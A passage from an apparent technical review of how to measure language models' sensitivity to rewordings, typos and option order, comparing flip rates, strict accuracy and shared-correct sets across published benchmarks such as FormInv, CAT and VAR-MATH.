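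The published figures are consistent with the paper's conclusion that GPT-4.1-Nano lost more right answers while Qwen more often moved between wrong ones, but they also allow other explanations. Both models changed about 58 answers, and Qwen had a net loss of 18 right answers. Qwen could have changed 18 answers from right to wrong, none from wrong to right, and 40 from one wrong answer to another. It could also have changed 38 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, with no changes between wrong answers. GPT-4.1-Nano had a net loss of 24, so it could have changed anywhere from 24 to 41 answers from right to wrong. Separate counts of right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes would show whether the paper's conclusion is correct.

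The 2-point gap between the models is also small enough that it could easily be chance. It is 6 questions in 300, and each model's drop has a standard error of about 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on how many answers changed between right and wrong.

Qwen's average loss of 6 points is a poor description of its results, because it lost 19 points on the vaccine tweets but only 1 on the research questions, and gained 2 on the medical exams. GPT-4.1-Nano's losses were spread more evenly, at 11, 9 and 4 points on the same three datasets.

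### Are offsetting changes harmless?

There is a good argument for ignoring flips when each question reaches the model once, in a single wording, and every wrong answer is equally harmful. The expected number of errors on N perturbed questions is then N(1 − A′), which does not depend on the flip rate or the recovery rate. Models P and Q in the previous section both scored 78% after the perturbation, so users who send such questions get 22 errors per 100 from either model, even though Q flipped far more answers. These users never see what the model would have answered to a different wording.

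Several researchers who measure flips accept at least part of this. Dutta and colleagues write that accuracy may be enough if the model's real task closely resembles the benchmark, and that flips are only a warning. But they also found that models with many flips could write worse. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 scored, most compressed versions of Llama 2 70B scored about 5% below the original. Results for the smaller models were mixed, and some compressed versions scored higher than the originals.

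Shewale and colleagues tested the consequences more directly. They used the original and compressed versions of their reward model (the one with 60 losses and 59 gains) to pick the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The two versions picked different solutions for half of the problems, but the final answers differed for only 4.5%. The data didn't show whether either version was more accurate.

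Stable accuracy can hide an increase in harm when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a perturbation makes ten correct answers about drug doses wrong and ten wrong answers about film trivia correct. Accuracy is unchanged, but if a dosing error is ten times as harmful as a trivia error, total harm rises by the equivalent of 90 trivia errors. In general, let cᵢ be the harm from an error on question i, and let Δᵢ be the change in the probability of that error. Expected total harm stays the same only if Σ cᵢΔᵢ = 0, but stable accuracy guarantees only that Σ Δᵢ = 0. The second condition implies the first if all errors are equally harmful, or if harm is uncorrelated with Δᵢ across questions.

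An overall score can also hide gains and losses that fall on different people. Hua and colleagues compressed ten models in five ways each and tested them for social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased on datasets where the overall bias score showed no significant change. That figure comes from open-ended conversations that another model labelled, so it is less certain than the 13–14% found on two multiple-choice datasets. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6% for some social groups and improved by as much as 14.1% for others, and the improvements don't compensate the groups that a model now treats worse.

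The argument also fails when someone asks a question more than once. A patient who rephrases a question and gets a different answer has to decide which to believe, and two colleagues who word the same query differently may act on contradictory advice. Some software depends on a model repeating its earlier output. Felicio mentions stored answers and tests that compare a new version with an old one, where any change matters, even from one wrong answer to another.

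An attacker can also choose the wording deliberately, trying several versions and keeping the one that fails. In that case, helpful flips are no use to the defender. In a test with wrong solutions written to be persuasive, Shewale and colleagues found that one compression method produced 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones across four reward models. With a different compression method and another family of reward models, the balance reversed, with 13 harmful flips and 41 helpful ones.

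Finally, changes that cancel on a benchmark may not cancel in use. At the flip and recovery rates of the running example, a model that starts at about 71% accuracy stays there, but on an easier task where it starts at 95%, its accuracy would fall by more than 8 points. The real fall should be smaller, because the flip rate would probably be lower on easier questions, where margins are wider. The only way to find out is to measure both rates on the task itself.

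Zhang and colleagues are also concerned that a changed answer at one step of a long task can trigger an irreversible action or mislead every later step. But an error the model would have made anyway does the same damage at the same step, so this is a better reason to weigh errors by their consequences than to count flips.

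## Is it enough to require a right answer to every rewording?

Strict accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly in every version tested. It gives no credit for repeated errors, and a wrong answer that becomes right doesn't offset a right answer that becomes wrong. It equals A(1 − F). Here A is clean accuracy, the share of original questions answered correctly, and F is the flip rate, the share of those correct answers that become wrong under at least one perturbation. A model therefore needs both high clean accuracy and a low flip rate to do well.

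The opposite measure is best-case accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly in at least one version. Accuracy on any single version lies between these two measures. In the running example, the model is right both times on 72 questions and at least once on 85, and its accuracies of 80% and 77% fall in between.

For multiple-choice questions, strict scoring also removes most of the credit for guessing. *MMBench* (2023), a benchmark of questions about images, introduced a version called CircularEval. The tester asks each question in every rotation of its options and stops as soon as the model fails. Suppose a model ignores the content and picks each of the n letters with a fixed probability. Its chance of passing every rotation is the product of these probabilities, which is largest when they are equal, at (1/n)ⁿ. That is 25% for two options and 0.4% for four.

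*WOVEN* (2026) used this rule to check that its training had taught models about the images, not just to balance their answer letters better. On one benchmark, the original model's strict accuracy was 0.4%, the same as guessing. The trained models still scored significantly higher than the original on all three benchmarks.

### Small gaps in accuracy grow with the number of versions

Suppose a model answers each version of a question correctly with probability p, independently of the other versions. Its chance of getting all k versions right is then

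strict accuracy = pᵏ

and its chance of getting at least one right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table shows strict accuracy for two such models.

| Versions (k) | p = 95% | p = 90% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 90.3% | 81.0% | 9.3 |
| 6 | 73.5% | 53.1% | 20.4 |
| 10 | 59.9% | 34.9% | 25.0 |
| 20 | 35.8% | 12.2% | 23.7 |

With six versions, a 5-point gap in accuracy becomes a 20-point gap in strict accuracy, although both models err at random and neither reacts to the wording. A large gap in strict accuracy is therefore weak evidence that one model is more sensitive to wording than another. Thomas and Thomas attribute most of the spread between their nine models to this compounding of errors across versions.

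Scores from tests with different numbers of versions of each question aren't comparable either. The weaker model scores 81% on a test with two versions, while the stronger one scores 60% on a test with ten. *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark on Japanese comics, had this problem because some of its questions have seven options, while those in MMBench have at most four. For questions with more than four options, it added a score based on the model's most frequent answer. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) replaced the all-or-nothing rule with the share of rotations answered correctly.

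The difference between ordinary accuracy on the original questions and strict accuracy is also a misleading measure of lost robustness. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) put new numbers into competition mathematics problems, making up to five variants of each, and recommend strict accuracy as the main score. The model Skywork-OR1-Math-7B scored 73.9% on the original problems from one competition and 57.0% on the strict measure, a fall of 16.9 points. Its average accuracy on the variants was 72.0%, so the new numbers lowered its score by only 1.9 points, and the scoring rule accounts for the other 15. Qwen2.5-MATH-7B fell from 36.9% to 2.0%, and its average accuracy on the variants was 22.7%, so the new numbers account for a much larger share of its fall, 14.2 of 34.9 points.

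### Real failures cluster on particular questions

The formula pᵏ usually underestimates strict accuracy, because some questions are harder than others however they are worded. If the model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, strict accuracy is the average of pᵢᵏ over the questions. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least pᵏ, where p is the average pᵢ, and the two are equal only if every question is equally hard. Suppose a model is always right on 80 questions and right half the time on the other 20. Its accuracy is 90%, and with six versions of each question its strict accuracy is about 80%, whereas pᵏ gives 53%.

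Strict accuracy can be much higher than it would be if a model's errors were independent. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, gave eight models medical exam questions with the options in ten different orders. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 56.8%. With independent errors, its strict accuracy would have been 0.4%, but it was 39.0%.

Conditional flip rates also grow with the number of rewordings, but more slowly when failures cluster on the same items. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that expose errors. Of the SimpleQuestions items GPT-5 had first answered correctly, it failed on a single paraphrase for 9.8% and on at least one of five for 25.3%. If failures were independent, the second figure would have been about 40%. These rates don't estimate how often ordinary rewordings cause errors, since the training rewarded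 paraphrases that caused them.

### Strict accuracy on computer programs

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) applied the strict rule to code in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* They used CRUXEval, a benchmark in which the model must predict the output of a short Python function for a given input. For each of 684 programs, they generated ten new inputs and ran the program to find the right outputs. Their "program-level strict robustness" is the share of programs for which the model predicts all ten outputs correctly. The last column shows what this share would be if errors were independent.

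| Model | Original input (%) | New inputs, average (%) | All ten new inputs right (%) | If independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 10.2 |
| Nemotron 7B | 46.2 | 43.3 | 4.4 | under 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 40.9 | 41.8 | 16.8 | under 0.1 |

The strict rule makes sense here because a model that really follows what a program does should handle any ordinary input. The last two rows also show that strict accuracy can rank models differently than accuracy does. Nemotron was slightly more accurate than Qwen on the new inputs, but Qwen got all ten right for almost four times as many programs.

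A new input changes the right answer, so this test measures understanding of the program more than insensitivity to wording. The models also ran at their default settings, so some of the failures may be random. But Spiess and colleagues also made changes that preserve the answer, and found a similar weakness. Renaming the variables lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99.2% to 75.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 99.2% to 98.4%. Even on the original inputs, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped to 76.2% when the prompt included added instructions to track data types and watch for program errors. Its near-perfect score seems to have depended on the benchmark's exact text.

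### Thirteen models on reworded questions

The July 2026 study by Faghih and colleagues compares strict, best-case and ordinary accuracy on rewordings that keep the answer the same. It covers four OpenAI models, two from Meta's Llama family and seven from Alibaba's Qwen family. The questions come from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which test factual knowledge, and from GSM8K and MATH-500, which test mathematics. The models answered in free text, without random sampling.

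GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, following a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone". A paraphrase then had to pass three checks:

- It shared less than 80% of its words with the original, which excluded near copies.
- GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as a judge, agreed that the two questions meant the same.
- A separate language model found that each question logically implied the other.

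Average accuracy over all wordings differed from accuracy on the original wording by less than 5 points in 42 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset. The largest difference was 7.3 points. Most of the exceptions were on GSM8K, where every model lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points.

Individual answers changed much more. For each question, the experimenters compared the label of the original answer with the most common label across the wordings. The labels for factual questions were right, wrong and not attempted. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy was 16.9% by either method, but the two labels differed on 23.1% of questions. The published rates imply that only about half of these 89 mismatches involved a right answer, with 22 questions going from right to not right and 22 going the other way. The other 45 or so switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

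The same caution applies to the share of questions that received conflicting labels, which reached just over 47% on three of the four datasets. One of those peaks came from Qwen3 1.7B on SimpleQA, where its best-case accuracy was 2.4%, so almost all of the conflicts were between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. That difference may matter to a user, but it doesn't show that rewording made the model lose a correct answer.

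The appendix gives conditional flip and recovery rates. These are the results for some of the models on TruthfulQA, without step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Conditional flip rate (%) | Recovery rate (%) | Strict accuracy (%) | Best-case accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 5.8 | 13.5 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 44.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 11.2 | 14.0 | 40.2 | 72.2 |
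| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 13.2 | 15.5 | 29.8 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 35.7 | 14.6 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8 | 21.1 | 8.5 | 13.1 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.9 | 33.8 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 37.4 |

These flip rates are lenient because they count a flip only when the majority answer is no longer right. By that standard, GPT-3.5 lost 13.2% of its right answers, but its strict accuracy implies that it got at least one wording wrong for about 43% of the questions it first got right. For GPT-4.1, the two figures are 5.8% and about 23%.

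Without reasoning, conditional flip rates were lower on the mathematics problems, from 1.9% to 16.0% on GSM8K and from 3.6% to 26.2% on MATH-500. The highest rate in the study, 83.3% on SimpleQA for Qwen3 0.6B with reasoning turned on, means little because it is based on only 6 right answers, 5 of which flipped.

Reasoning reduced the instability but didn't remove it. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B answered all 141 of its MATH-500 questions correctly in the original wording, but failed at least one rewording on about 3% or 6% of them, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. The tables disagree on strict accuracy for the mathematics datasets. They differ more for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, where one table gives 70.0% and another gives 87.2%. The 70.0% figure fits the other published results better.

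### One bad paraphrase can fail a whole question

Strict accuracy is especially vulnerable to mistakes in the test, since one faulty paraphrase can make a model fail a question that it answers correctly in every valid wording. On GSM8K, human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the pairs they examined. If the other 7.6% were faulty and spread at random, about 47% of questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Some of the disagreements may be the annotators' own mistakes, and not every faulty paraphrase changes the answer, but faulty paraphrases could still lower strict accuracy substantially.

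Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a second judge, which raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7%. They conclude that their findings hold, which is clearly right for the weaker models. When the second judge was GPT-5, the mismatch rate for Qwen3 0.6B rose from 17.7% to 18.8%. But it fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, and by about half for GPT-4.1-mini. A good part of the little instability the strongest models showed on these problems may have come from the paraphrases.

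### Does one right answer show that the model knows?

Faghih and colleagues interpret best-case accuracy as a model's latent knowledge. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess a free-text answer correctly, so one right answer is strong evidence that it has the information. This argument is reasonable for a question about an obscure name or date, but it fails for multiple-choice questions, where a model guessing among four options would get at least one of eight versions right 90% of the time. Each added version also raises best-case accuracy and lowers strict accuracy.

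Even if a model has the knowledge, a user who sees several conflicting answers can't tell which one is right. The study tested whether having the model paraphrase the question before answering would recover that knowledge. For most models, it mainly made them more willing to guess. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more right answers, but most of them also gave many more wrong ones because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% right and 39.5% wrong to 12.3% right and 68.2% wrong, so the share of its attempted answers that were right fell from 19% to 15%. Only GPT-4.1 gained right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones.

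### One failure in twenty counts the same as twenty

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with each question worded 20 ways. On 40 of the questions, the first model fails one wording and the second fails all 20. The first model gets 2% of its answers wrong and the second gets 40% wrong, a difference most users would notice within minutes. Strict accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, because it is 60% for both models.

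A reader can recover some of the missing information if the tester also reports average accuracy over the same versions. The average number of failures on each failed question is

k(1 − average accuracy)/(1 − strict accuracy)

which is 1 for the first model and 20 for the second. In the code test, it is about 2 of the ten inputs for GPT-5 Nano and 4.7 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 therefore failed on more programs and also failed more thoroughly on each.

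Another remedy is to give partial credit. In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) multiply the share of rotations answered correctly by a factor that shrinks as the model spreads its choices over more options. A four-option question answered correctly in three of four rotations scores 0.45, compared with zero under strict scoring. They also object that strict accuracy is less repeatable. Over five runs of Gemini-Pro, its standard deviation was 6.3% of its average, compared with 3.3% for ordinary accuracy. But the percentage is higher partly because the strict scores were so low. They ranged over 1.6 points, from 7.4% to 9.0%, while ordinary accuracy ranged over 2.4 points.

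Cavalin and colleagues still give each question full credit or none, but let the tester choose the minimum share c of its versions that the model must get right. They plot the result for every c from 0 to 1, and strict accuracy is the point at c = 1. They warn that high thresholds may penalize a model too heavily and low ones may make it look better than it is.

The ranking of two models on the medical questions depends on the choice of threshold. Llama-3-8B-Instruct beat Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a version trained further on medical text, by 39.0% to 33.2% on strict accuracy, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly under every order. On average accuracy, the medical model won by 65.9% to 56.8%.

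The area under the full curve equals the average accuracy, because a question answered correctly in 70% of its versions counts as correct at every threshold up to 0.7. The curve's end point, at a threshold of 1, is the strict accuracy. Reporting both accuracies and the number of versions therefore conveys much of what the curve shows.

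## Is it fair to count flips only among correct answers?

Strict accuracy depends on how many questions a model can answer and on how easily rewording the questions changes those answers. Testers use the conditional flip rate to isolate the second factor by leaving out the questions the model first got wrong.

The argument for this restriction is that a change to the input can make an answer wrong only if it was right before. Suppose one model gets 95 of 100 questions right, another gets 50 right, and adding typos changes none of their answers. Their accuracies with typos are 95% and 50%, but the typos didn't cause the difference. *RobustBlack* (2024) compares image classifiers by attack success rate for this reason, since a classifier's accuracy under attack depends on its initial performance as much as on its robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restrict their attack success rate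 to correct answers for a similar reason, to separate ordinary errors from the effect of the attack.

Counting flips only among correct answers leaves out little in studies of adversarial attacks, because an attacker only tries to break right answers. But typos and rewordings also turn some wrong answers into right ones, which this count misses. Models also differ in which questions they get right, so their flip rates are measured on different sets of questions.

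### Every model has its own set of questions

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and two models are equally sensitive to typos. For both, a typo flips 2% of right answers to easy questions and 20% of right answers to hard ones. The stronger model gets all the easy questions and 40 of the hard ones right. On average it loses 1 + 8 = 9 of its 90 right answers, so its conditional flip rate is 10%. The weaker model gets all the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones right. It loses 1 + 2 = 3 of its 60, or 5%, so it looks twice as robust.

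A general formula gives the size of this effect. Let cᵢ be the chance that a model first gets question i right, and fᵢ the chance that the perturbation breaks a right answer to it. Then

F = average f + Cov(c, f)/average c

where Cov is the covariance over the questions. In the example, the average of f is 11% for both models. The covariance is negative, because the questions that the models get right more often are also the safer ones. Selection therefore takes 1 point off the stronger model's flip rate and 6 points off the weaker model's.

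This adapts a result from *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026), which studied tests of whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer. Pan and Pan changed one intermediate value in an arithmetic problem and checked whether the model gave the new right answer. GLM-5.3 did so on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems, but on 58.1% of the 515 it had first solved correctly. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points in the same direction, though the two smallest gaps could be due to chance. Differences in the number of steps per problem accounted for about 43% of GLM-5.3's gap.

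Counting flips only among correct answers makes weak models look better than they are. Yet the weakest models that Faghih and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA had much higher conditional flip rates than the strongest. Selection can't have created that difference, although lucky guesses among the weak models' correct answers may have contributed to it.

### Repairs and constant answers

In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording the answer options of English multiple-choice questions turned 149 right answers wrong and 102 wrong answers right, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. A flip rate that covers only the originally right answers includes the 149 and leaves out the 102, although both groups show that the model was sensitive to the wording.

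Models had chosen some of the original right answers only because they were short, common expressions, such as "mutualism". In other questions, the original wording had kept models from choosing the right answer. For example, one model chose the correct electric charge only after "charge of -3" became "negative three charge". Using the conditional flip rate means treating the original wording as the true test of what a model knows, but these cases show that the original wording can be as arbitrary as the new one.

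The rate also depends on which version the tester calls the original. In the running example, the model loses 8 of its 80 right answers, or 10%. If the tester swaps the two versions, it loses 5 of 77, or 6.5%. For typos, the clean text is the obvious original, but with two good phrasings of a question, neither is. *Mind the instructions* (2023) avoids the problem by measuring agreement on the questions that a model gets right in either version. The example has 85 such questions, and correctness changes on 13 of them, or 15%, whichever version comes first.

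Counting flips only among correct answers also rewards a model that ignores the question. A model that always picks the first option gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, and its conditional flip rate is zero as long as the options stay in place. Reporting accuracy next to the flip rate exposes such a model, unless all the questions have the same right answer. For example, on a test made only of true statements, a model that always answers "true" also has perfect accuracy.

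### The reworded theorems in FormInv

The most careful attempt to fix these problems is *FormInv*, a benchmark by Thomas and Thomas. They took true theorems from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, and asked nine models whether each one was true or false. The main test has 50 theorems and a larger edition has 103. GPT-4o reworded the theorems in up to eight ways, such as making an active sentence passive, reversing an inequality or replacing a term with its definition, producing about six rewordings per theorem. GPT-4o itself correctly answered "true" to the statement that every natural number divides zero, but "false" to the statement that zero has every natural number as a divisor.

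Their "Conditional Inconsistency Rate" is the share of theorems a model first judged correctly for which at least one valid rewording led to a wrong answer. To score every model on the same questions, they also calculated the rate on their shared-correct set, the 43 theorems that all nine models first judged correctly. DeepSeek V3 flipped on 2 of the 43 (4.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 18 (41.9%).

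Most of the other models were too close together to rank. Thomas and Thomas repeated the test with eight randomized runs per item and counted a flip only if the model got a rewording right in at most a quarter of the runs. The table gives each model's flip rate under this rule, among the theorems it first got right, but the figures for the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, come from single runs and count every flip.

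| Model | Theorems with a flip (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.0 | 0–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.2 | 2–16 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 2–17 |
| o4-mini | 10.0 | 2–20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.6 | 2–21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 | 2–19 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18.4 | 8–31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.4 | 23–50 |

Thomas and Thomas decline to rank the models in the middle. They say that Haiku's interval is separate from every other model's, but it overlaps with DeepSeek R1's. Haiku is clearly worse than the other six models.

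The larger edition gives similar results. All models judged 84 of its 103 theorems correctly, and on these Haiku flipped on 41.7% and DeepSeek V3 on 9.5%. This set includes the original 50 theorems, although the paper calls it independent. If the answers on those 50 were the same as before, Haiku flipped on 17 (41%) of the 41 new theorems that all models judged correctly, and DeepSeek V3 on 6 (15%). That ratio is less than three, compared with about nine in the paper's headline. The larger ratio depends heavily on DeepSeek V3 having flipped on only two theorems in the first set.

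Every theorem in the test is true, so Thomas and Thomas also had to check that the models weren't simply favoring one answer. They wrote a false version of each of the 50 theorems by making one subtle change, such as dropping a condition. Sonnet was 93.2% accurate and Haiku 89.3% on a balanced mixture of true and false statements, so neither was just answering "true". Rewording led Haiku to reject 39.6% of the true theorems it had first accepted, but to accept only 14.6% of the false ones it had first rejected. For Sonnet, the figures were 12.8% and 6.7%. Both models seem to lean towards "false" when the wording is unusual, which raises their flip rates on a test of true theorems. Haiku is still less stable than Sonnet on both kinds of statement.

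### Does a shared-correct set remove the effect of accuracy?

Thomas and Thomas argue that flips on the shared theorems show a gap between Haiku and DeepSeek V3 that "accuracy cannot see", because all models have the same accuracy on the original wording of those theorems. Their claim holds only for accuracy on the original wording. On a shared-correct set, that accuracy is 100% and there are no wrong answers for a rewording to correct, so the share of theorems with a flip is exactly one minus strict accuracy. Strict accuracy therefore shows the same gap, with Haiku at 58.1% and DeepSeek V3 at 95.3% on the 43 theorems.

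Errors still compound over the rewordings. If a model fails each rewording of a theorem 2% of the time, independently, it fails at least one of six about 11% of the time and at least one of seven about 13% of the time. Accuracy over all the wordings of the shared theorems ranged from 87% to 97%. With six independent rewordings, those two accuracies would give flip rates of 57% and 17%, a gap of 40 points. The observed flip rates were 41.9% and 4.7%, a gap of 37 points, so a moderate difference in accuracy on the rewordings is enough to produce a gap that large. By the same arithmetic, the observed flip rates correspond to failure rates of about 8.7% and 0.8% per rewording. The difference between the models is real, but a user who asks each question once would see a gap of about 8 points instead of 37.

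Thomas and Thomas used a permutation test to conclude that compounding explains most of the spread in strict accuracy. They shuffled each model's right and wrong marks over all theorems and wordings 10,000 times, which keeps its accuracy the same but breaks any link between errors and particular theorems. After shuffling, the best and worst models differed by 40.3 points in strict accuracy, compared with 32.0 points in the real data. Real strict accuracy was also about 9 points higher on average than shuffled strict accuracy, a significant difference for six of the eight models tested, so errors also cluster on particular theorems. Thomas and Thomas report no such test for the Conditional Inconsistency Rate, which counts errors over the same rewordings.

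*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) uses similar reasoning to control for accuracy. It groups related questions into bundles and compares the number of bundles a model gets entirely right with what other models of the same accuracy could achieve. Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 questions right, and the questions form five pairs. If its two errors fall in the same pair, it gets four pairs right, the most possible at that accuracy. If they fall in different pairs, it gets three. Two randomly placed errors would share a pair one time in nine, so a model with four correct pairs is unusually consistent for its accuracy. This comparison uses every question, including those the model got wrong.

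Compounding exaggerates the gaps between models, but it doesn't necessarily change their order if every model sees the same paraphrases. *PSF-Med* (2026), a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about medical images, also counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase changes the answer. On 500 questions, the paper compared this flip rate with the share of all paraphrase pairs that received different answers. The two rates had a correlation of 0.94 and produced the same ranking of models.

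Even with the shared set, models that were more accurate on the original theorems tended to flip less. Thomas and Thomas report a rank correlation of −0.57 between that accuracy and the Conditional Inconsistency Rate, and −0.59 in the larger edition. They accept that the rate is therefore not independent of ability. But with only nine models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.70 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so these figures are weak evidence of any relationship.

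### The weakest model chooses the questions

A question enters the shared-correct set only if every model gets it right, so the weakest model largely determines which questions remain. Adding one poor model to a comparison can shrink the set and change the scores of all the others.

This hardly matters in *FormInv*, where 43 of 50 theorems remain, but adding models can exclude a much larger share. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, needed a shared set of questions for 49 models and model versions. Only 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, or 7.3%, qualified. These were mostly simpler factual questions, with many from categories such as high school psychology and marketing and none from 9 of the 57 subjects.

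Models may rank differently on the easiest questions than on harder ones. Thomas and Thomas also tested 100 harder theorems, on which accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%. They measured instability as the standard deviation of a model's right and wrong marks across the wordings of a theorem. Reasoning models were not clearly more stable on the easier theorems, but on the harder ones DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini were the two most stable of the nine models. A shared-correct set would exclude most of the questions on which this advantage appeared.

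A small common set also makes it harder to tell models apart. *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of logical reasoning, ran one expensive model on only 70 questions. When it compared all models on those 70, only 15 of 55 pairs differed significantly in accuracy. When it compared each pair on all the questions both models had answered, 35 pairs did.

Testers can compare the flip rates of each pair of models on the questions that both first got right. A weak third model's errors then don't reduce the number of questions used to compare two strong ones. But each comparison uses a different set of questions, so the results may not form a single ranking. For example, model A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A.

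### Faulty paraphrases look like flips

If a paraphrase changes a question's meaning, a model that reads it correctly may change its answer and look unstable. Thomas and Thomas found many such paraphrases in their own material. For example, GPT-4o took the theorem that a number divides the sum of two others if it divides each of them, and reworded it as "exactly when it divides each". This is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. Of the 15 rewordings they checked that changed a connecting phrase in this way, 7 were wrong. Removing those 7 cut the failure rate on this type of rewording from 22% to about 11%.

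One way to find such errors with little effort is to flag any rewording that at least six of nine models, or three of four in a smaller panel, fail after getting the original right. This rule flagged 11 rewordings in *FormInv*, which were excluded before the flip rates were calculated.

Removing four flagged paraphrases from MathCheck, a published benchmark, moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, which shows both the value and the limits of such flagging. One of the paraphrases led most models to give the full distance of a throw instead of how far it reached beyond a certain range. GPT-4o had been marked correct on three of the four, and the other three models on none, so removing them lowered GPT-4o's count from 122 groups to 119 and left the others unchanged. But second and fourth place were then only two groups apart out of 125, so the new order is no more certain than the old one.

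The rule can't distinguish a faulty paraphrase from a valid one that most models misread. Removing a valid paraphrase would deny credit to any model that understood it. The rule also misses errors that models overlook. When Thomas and Thomas read 40 of the MathCheck groups, they found four more faulty paraphrases that the rule hadn't flagged. One had changed "four times as old" to "four times more than", and the models had given the intended answer anyway. A person still needs to read the flagged items and a sample of the rest.

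The share of flips that come from faulty paraphrases depends on the material. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a model on questions about chest X-rays and found that only 10 of 114 flips came from rewordings that changed or reversed the clinical question.

### Many flipped answers were barely right

Counting flips only among correct answers treats those answers as equally secure, but a model can prefer the right option by a wide margin or by almost nothing. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, an October 2026 study of French text, shows how much the margin matters. The study left out apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), removed accents ("ecole" for "école") or added typos based on French keyboards. In the stronger of two versions, it altered about 10% of the words, or 5% for apostrophes.

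These edits rarely changed the meaning. Two language models screened all 4,200 questions, and three human annotators checked a random 210 as well as the cases where the screening had failed. The researchers had to replace only four questions.

They tested six models on 3,360 of the questions, which covered seven tasks, from mathematics to judging product reviews. They sorted each model's originally correct answers into quarters by the margin between its two most probable options. The table gives results for the stronger edits, with flip rates calculated from the published counts.

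| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Conditional flip rate (%) | Flip rate in the quarter with the smallest margins (%) | Flip rate in the other three quarters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 4.6 | 15.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4 | 8.5 | 21.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9 | 4.6 | 15.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7 | 3.4 | 11.8 | 0.6 |

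For five of the six models, 83% to 94% of the harmful flips came from the quarter of correct answers with the smallest margins. For Gemma-3-4B, the figure was 63%. The chest X-ray study found a similar pattern using entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. A randomly chosen flipped answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen stable one about 82% of the time.

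A model's conditional flip rate depends on the share of its right answers that have small margins. Suppose that, for two models, an edit flips 15% of right answers with small margins and 0.5% of those with large margins. If 10% of the first model's right answers have small margins and 40% of the second's do, their flip rates are about 2% and 6%. The second model looks three times as fragile, although an edit is equally likely to flip right answers with similar margins in either model.

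A shared-correct set ensures that the models answer the same questions, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a question that is easy for one model can be a close call for another. Thomas and Thomas describe the theorems in their set as ones that each model "demonstrably" knows, but one right answer to a true-or-false question doesn't show how secure that knowledge is.

Testers with access to the probabilities can compare models at similar margins. The quarters in the table don't match margins across models, because each model's answers were sorted separately, and one model's smallest margins may be wider than another's. Testers also need to adjust the probabilities before comparing margins. The French study found that the Gemma models were far too confident, so a given margin meant less for them than for the Qwen models.

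Whether to adjust for margin depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer who wants to know why one model flips more than another should compare them at similar margins, since that separates sensitivity to the edit from uncertainty about the answer. Someone choosing a model for users who make typos should not adjust, because a typo that turns a right answer into a wrong one hurts the user however small the margin was.

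## How many answers would flip if nothing were changed?

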